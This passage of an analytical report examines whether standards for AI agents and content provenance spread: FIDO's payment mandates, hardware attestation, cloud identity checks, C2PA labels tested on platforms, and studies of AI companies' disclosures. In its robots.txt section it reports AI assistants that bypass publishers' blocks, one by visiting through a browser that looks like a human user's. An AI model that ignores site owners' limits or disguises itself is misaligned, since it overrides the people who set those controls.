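FIDO's payment work comes closest to the signed record. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reports that Google has contributed its Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google.

Under Google's protocol, a buyer signs a statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms. For example, the travel company might approve one room in Lisbon for up to $200 a night. The merchant signs the actual basket, and the parties to the payment can check it against what the buyer approved. If the agent books a suite for $900, the signed statements show that it exceeded its instructions. The protocol would not cover a cancellation that involves no payment, so it covers only part of what agents do.

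Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by AI agents need proof of the agent's identity, limits set by a person, and a way to trace and withdraw authority. He compares this with the late American move to chip cards. He has an interest in the success of FIDO's standards, but the comparison also points to an advantage, because Mastercard and Visa lead the payments group and could repeat their chip-card liability shift by making whoever skipped the check responsible for a disputed purchase by an agent.

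Their protocol could still face competition abroad. Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ payment network, launched its own protocol in April 2026. By September, ten digital wallets and seven payment companies were working with Ant on their plans, according to company figures in The Paypers' *NETS joins Ant International's AMP*. These figures don't measure payments.

### Proving what a machine runs

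Cloud providers adopt security standards themselves, but they can also require them of others. As adopters, they can offer hardware attestation, which is proof of what software a machine is running:

1. When a server starts, a protected part of its processor takes a digital fingerprint of the first software to load. Each piece of software then does the same for the next.
2. A customer who wants proof sends the machine a random number.
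3. The processor signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
5. If they match, the customer releases the agent's credentials to the machine.

The random number prevents a compromised machine from replaying an old answer. Even so, attestation shows only which software started, not that the software is free of flaws or that the model will make sensible decisions. Somebody also has to update the list of approved fingerprints whenever the software changes, which for an agent may be every week.

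Caliptra is a shared design for the protected part of the processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 and made it open source. Without a shared design, a cloud provider that buys chips from several manufacturers has to study a different secret design for each. Caliptra saves that work, as a common protocol would. The provider and the chip maker both benefit even if no hotel asks for proof, so Caliptra has a good chance of spreading without outside pressure. It will spread slowly, because a provider can't add it to old processors. If a provider replaced a fifth of its servers each year, and every new one had Caliptra, it would take two and a half years to have it in half its servers.

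Banks already pay cloud providers for attested machines to protect their own data, but a hotel that wanted to check agents' proof would have to build a system for it, even though most agents arrive without any. The hotel would face the same problem as the first tool vendor to demand signed records.

One answer is to sell the whole chain as a service. In November, the technology firms Affinidi and Terminal 3 announced a network called Tenon. According to CNA's *2 tech firms team up to build network*, Tenon would confirm each agent's identity and authority, apply each organisation's rules, and keep a log that neither agents nor administrators could alter. The firms plan to start with financial services, where an unauthorised transfer costs a lot. These are the firms' own claims about a network they have yet to build. If Tenon succeeded, its operators would control access to it and could set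 prices for everyone who depended on it.

### Why a provider waits for its rivals

Cloud providers could also do more to identify their customers, who may supply little more than an e-mail address and a payment card to rent a server. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. Identity checks would make it harder to run harmful agents anonymously, but many of the people they protected would not be the provider's customers.

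Suppose a provider has a million new applicants a year and each check costs $2. If it acts alone, 3% of applicants go to a rival that asks fewer questions, and each would have brought in $200 of profit. If every provider checks, only 0.5% give up. These numbers are invented:

| Millions of dollars a year | One provider checks | All providers check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the checks | 2 | 2 |
| Profit lost with departing customers | 6 | 1 |
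| Total | 8 | 3 |

If the checks also saved the provider $5 million in unpaid bills from fake accounts, it would lose $3 million by acting alone but gain $2 million if its rivals acted too. A credible common start date might solve this coordination problem. If the checks saved only $1 million, the provider would lose money even if all its rivals took part, so only a law or a payment would persuade it.

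An American rule would remove the disadvantage against American rivals but not against foreign ones. Identification would also put privacy at risk, because providers would hold more personal documents that criminals could steal. It would not have prevented July's break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was a known company testing its own models.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run marketplaces where other companies sell software, including tools for agents. Each could refuse to list any tool that handles private data without authorisation. If compliance cost $40,000, a vendor earning $200,000 a year through the marketplace would pay, while one earning $20,000 would probably leave. The provider would then lose its commission on those sales, perhaps to a rival with looser rules. It could keep more small vendors by supplying a free identity service.

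A free service might also tie vendors to the provider. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, warns that large technology companies already bundle agents with their own products and restrict rivals, and that agents could later impose unreasonable commissions. He directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. His concern is a good reason to make marketplaces accept any identity service that follows the open standard, though it doesn't rule out a listing requirement.

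### Where self-interest runs out

The parts of this system that save a firm money or protect its own property need the least help:

| Part | Who gains | Likely to spread without a lever? |
|---|---|---|
| Common connecting protocol | Developers and vendors, through less custom work | Yes |
| Logins for private or paid tools | The vendor that requires them | Mostly |
| Narrow permissions and quick withdrawal | The business that deploys the agent | Only if customers ask |
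| Agents that identify themselves honestly | Websites and tool vendors | No |
| Shared records of actions | Whoever is in the right in a dispute | In payments, perhaps |
| Reports of incidents | Other companies | Only in part |
| Caliptra in new processors | Chip makers and cloud providers | Yes |
| Customer identification | The public | No |

Open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms, contrasts with the first row. FinTech Weekly's *Open Standards Will Unlock Agentic AI's Next Breakthrough in Fintech* notes that banks had to do most of the work, and that adoption was slow and uneven even under pressure from regulators. But Square and Shopify built MCP servers for their own services because agents could bring them business.

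Software suppliers may adopt authentication more because they want to charge for access than because of any security guideline. According to El Financiero's *Los agentes inteligentes que pueden ayudarnos a ponernos de acuerdo* (2026), some suppliers limit access to their own agents, while others admit outside agents but charge for each operation. Under either policy, a supplier has to identify who is making a request. The danger is that suppliers will use security as an excuse to keep out competitors, or set prices that make agents uneconomic.

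An agent's developer has the least incentive to follow a rule that burdens the developer and benefits somebody else. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but no law requires visitors to obey it. SPUR, a coalition of news publishers, says that Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity all state in their documentation that their assistants may bypass the file, according to Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*. Anthropic says its assistant obeys the file.

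The five companies argue that a person, not a machine, has prompted the visit. This is a real disagreement about what the rule covers, since a person could open the same page in an ordinary browser. But the argument also suits companies whose products are more useful when they can read everything. A publisher cannot easily enforce its own view, because Meta's assistant often visits through a browser that looks like a human user's, according to SPUR's co-founder. Legal action may not help either, as Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that used its shopping site without permission and lost.

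Business customers may be the most practical source of pressure for the middle rows. Mondaq reports that more of them are asking for MCP compliance when they invite bids. Because MCP makes authorisation optional, they should instead ask suppliers to show that their tools reject a token meant for another service, refuse a request outside the token's permissions, and stop working within minutes of access being withdrawn. Demonstrating these controls would take an afternoon for a vendor that already has them, and other vendors will have to build them to win the contract.

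## Telling adoption from endorsement

A customer can test one vendor's controls in an afternoon, but anyone judging a whole standard has to rely on counts. The easiest counts to find measure support for a standard and say little about its use. Five measures separate the two, and each is harder to reach than the one before:

| Measure | Evidence that proves it | Weaker evidence that people often accept |
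|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | A signed commitment or membership list | A quotation in somebody else's press release |
| Built into a product | A test of a version that customers can buy | An announcement of future support |
| Switched on | The share of real files, messages or actions that use it | The number of products that offer it |
| Checked by the recipient | The share of forged or altered items that recipients refuse or flag | The number of signed items |
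| Shown to reduce harm | Total losses, compared with similar users who lack the standard | Lower losses among adopters alone |

A standard can do well on one measure and badly on another. Dutch firms had signed about half of .nl domain names at a time when access providers checked only 22% of look-ups. Many MCP servers supported the protocol without requiring callers to log in.

Counting the firms that adopt a standard can also mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 AI developers sign their agents' actions, but the other ten developers' agents take 95% of all actions. The signed record then covers only 5% of actions, even though 90% of developers have adopted it.

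Membership counts are even weaker evidence of adoption. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for labelling media, including AI-generated media. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of the standard. In July, C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) described the same group as more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates "supporting the standard". The July wording is easier to believe, because joining a group takes far less work than running a live application.

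The Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* reports that the Adobe-led group, which promotes the standard, grew from 4,000 to 5,000 members in eight months. The increase shows growing interest but not how many new members label anything. The group's *Marketplace* is more useful because it lists products and marks those that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

### Making, carrying and showing a label

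C2PA's label, called a Content Credential, is a signed history of a file. The process, based on C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), works like this:

1. An image generator writes statements about a picture, including when it made the picture, the software's name and the fact that an AI model produced it.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture and adds that to the statements.
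3. It signs the result with a private key and attaches a certificate that lets others check the signature.
4. It stores the label in the file or keeps it separately, for example in the cloud.
5. If someone edits the picture, the editing program adds a new signed label that refers to the original and describes the changes.
6. A platform checks the signature and fingerprint, reads whether AI was involved, and shows viewers a notice.

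The label can also record the prompt and mark which part of a picture AI changed. It records the signing software's claims and does not detect AI itself. The label's certificate identifies that software, not the person who made the picture.

AI developers have to label everything their models produce, including output generated through other companies' products. In October 2025 OpenAI labelled videos from its Sora app but not those from the version it offered to software developers. Editing tools have to carry the existing label forward, and the sites and services that store and deliver files have to leave it in place. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its label when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking.

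Platforms have the hardest job because any change to a file breaks the match with its fingerprint. A platform that compresses videos has to check the label first, then sign a new one or show its own notice. An invisible watermark can help recover a lost label, but only if the platform looks for it.

### What a certificate costs

C2PA charges no licence fee, but a product needs a certificate from an approved authority before other products will fully trust its labels. To get one, it must go through the conformance programme that C2PA launched in late 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company signs a legal agreement, supplies diagrams and documents, and explains how it protects its keys. The programme then gives the product one of two assurance levels.

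Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that companies at first had to declare their own compliance because audits would have delayed the launch. A place on the list of conforming products is therefore stronger evidence than membership, but weaker than an independent test. The list of approved authorities replaced an interim list on 1 January 2026, and checking software no longer has to accept certificates from the old list. A count of signed files may therefore include some that recipients do not trust.

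Each certificate authority sets its own prices, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. Since June 2026 one of them, SSL.com, has offered a free one-year certificate at the lower assurance level. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, argues that good standards stall when small teams cannot afford the first step. SSL.com also sells a paid tier to firms that outgrow the free one.

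Grove promises up to 10,000 time-stamps with each free certificate. Time-stamps keep signatures credible after the certificate expires. SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, lists 2,500 a year. At that rate, an app that time-stamped every file could sign only about seven files a day.

The certificate may be a small part of the expense. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, lists the other work: protecting keys, controlling access, renewing certificates, monitoring the service and keeping up with changes to the standard. His employer, DigiCert, sells a service that does this for its customers, so it gains if the work sounds difficult. But most of this work would remain even if every certificate were free. Let's Encrypt removed the labour as well as the price, but a C2PA applicant still has to satisfy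 a reviewer.

### Five links at 80%

Suppose a label depends on five links: the developer signs the file, the download keeps the label, the editing tool carries it forward, the platform reads it, and the platform shows a notice. If each link works 80% of the time and failures are independent, the share of labels that reach viewers is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

Perfecting one link would raise the share of labels that arrive to only 41%. For 80% to arrive, every link would have to work about 96% of the time.

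As with the signed record, though, failures may not be independent, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 80%. The only way to find out is to post labelled files and check what viewers see.

### What viewers saw

Journalists have run three such tests:

| Test | What they posted | What viewers saw |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | A notice on one platform |
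| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | Correct labels on 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | Correct labels on 67% at best and 14% at worst |

In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), every platform removed the video's Content Credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in a description they had to open. It labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

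One clip is a small sample, and not every platform had promised to label video. Meta and Pinterest had mentioned only images. TikTok had less excuse. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok had said it would automatically label AI media from other companies' tools if the files carried Content Credentials.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed media from their own generators. The overall result matches the 33% in the invented chain by coincidence, since Indicator did not measure five separate links.

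Adobe's Andy Parsons, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the labels but sometimes use them only internally. When a platform keeps the labels internal, its viewers don't get the information in them.

In Indicator's March retest, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the media, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform not to improve since October. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Those three platforms can evidently show a label when a file carries a usable signal, so some of their remaining failures probably occurred because the generator had not supplied one. Meta, for instance, did not appear to add Content Credentials to media from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's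 steering committee.

Both audits counted notices regardless of what triggered them. Some may have come from a watermark or a platform's own records, so the figures are a better measure of how well labelling works overall than of how much C2PA contributes.

There is little evidence that labels reduce harm. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage that found labels did inform people that content was fake. But people making malicious fakes can choose tools that add no label, and viewers who come to expect labels might trust an unlabelled fake more. Checking tools have the same limitation. OpenAI lets people upload an image to see whether its tools made it, but draws no conclusion if it finds no signal. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

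### Labelling becomes a legal duty

Labelling rules in California and the European Union were due to take effect in summer 2026. India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved rules or were about to apply them, according to Indicator. A California law signed in October 2025 will require large platforms to make information about AI's role in a piece of content "conspicuously available".

These laws give platforms a reason to act that C2PA could not, but they may not lead platforms to adopt its standard. Shanley points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AI Transparency Act requires C2PA, so a company might comply in another way. The March audit came before the summer dates, so it cannot show whether the laws worked. Repeating it with the same generators and platforms would be a better test than counting companies that claim to comply.

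### Scoring the White House promises of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders probe its models for weaknesses.

For each company and question, two researchers looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

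Companies scored best on labels and watermarks, averaging 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models, and companies with nothing to label could pass automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Even that score is consistent with the poor results on platforms, because none of the four questions is about whether viewers see the label. One is about whether a company works with other firms and standards bodies, which is endorsement. Meta scored 100%, but its platform Instagram later did worst in Indicator's retest.

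The weakest item was protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir scores 0% in their text and 100% in their table. Either average is the lowest of the eight items.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still be acting. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some commitments, such as protecting children, were too vague to score with much confidence. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether companies changed their behaviour.

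The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped them, but they are also among the largest developers and may publish more.

### What agent developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as of the end of 2025. The gap between policy and evidence is wide:

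| Item | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Public information refers to a safety framework | 15 |
| Has a safety document about the agent itself, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Discloses no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Has no public information about outside testing | 23 |
| Supports watermarks or similar marks on the media it generates | 3 |

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, so the 30 agents had 240 safety entries in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries. The share missing was 66% for agents sold to businesses and 44% for chat-based agents.

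They did not test the agents, and only four developers commented in any detail on their entries. A business supplier may also show test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer who finds a blank should ask for the results before assuming there are none. But others affected by the agent, such as a hotel that receives its requests, usually have no contract that would let them ask.

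### Early signs of a stall

Impressions of momentum are unreliable. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) remarked in October 2025 that efforts to set industry standards for AI labels seemed to have slowed. Five months later, Indicator found that four of five platforms had improved. More specific signs give better warning, provided that somebody also looks for evidence against them:

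| Sign | Why it is worrying | What would show a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots end without renewal | Firms tried the standard and would not pay to continue | The firms moved it into ordinary service |
| Products leave support off by default | Most customers never change the setting | Measured use is rising anyway, or the supplier has set a date for changing the default |
| Deadlines keep moving | Firms learn that waiting costs nothing | Each extension covers fewer firms, and more of the others are ready |
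| Rival drafts appear | Firms wait to see which will win | The drafts do different jobs, or one product can cheaply support both |
| Fees are still unpublished at launch | Firms cannot budget, and may fear high prices later | Firms can get a binding quotation or a free service |

Pilots can be hard to interpret because firms announce the start more often than the end. Asking a participant whether it has a budget for next year will usually show whether the pilot is continuing. Two Australian banks built SET card-payment systems but left them switched off, which was a clearer warning than any announcement.

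A default setting needs a similar check at both ends of a connection. For example, servers that used congestion marking only when clients asked for it would have been little cause for concern if clients had been due to start asking by a fixed date.

Extensions are most harmful when they reward the firms that did least. The EU's delay of its high-risk AI duties gives slow firms more time, while firms that prepared early paid costs they could have postponed. Fuel stations also got extra years to accept chip cards at the pump, but that extension covered only one trade, and chip use grew rapidly elsewhere.

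Rival drafts split the market for video compression, but Google's SynthID watermark is less of a threat to C2PA than it may appear. This is because OpenAI's checking tool looks for both, and a watermark may survive when a platform strips the C2PA label from a file.

C2PA only partly shows the warning sign on fees. It left prices to the certificate authorities, but SSL.com's free tier now lets small firms start at the lower assurance level. Firms that need the higher level still have to ask for a price. The planned standards authority for frontier AI has not announced its fees, which is normal before a body is set up. If it opens for membership without a fee schedule, small developers will have good reason to wait.
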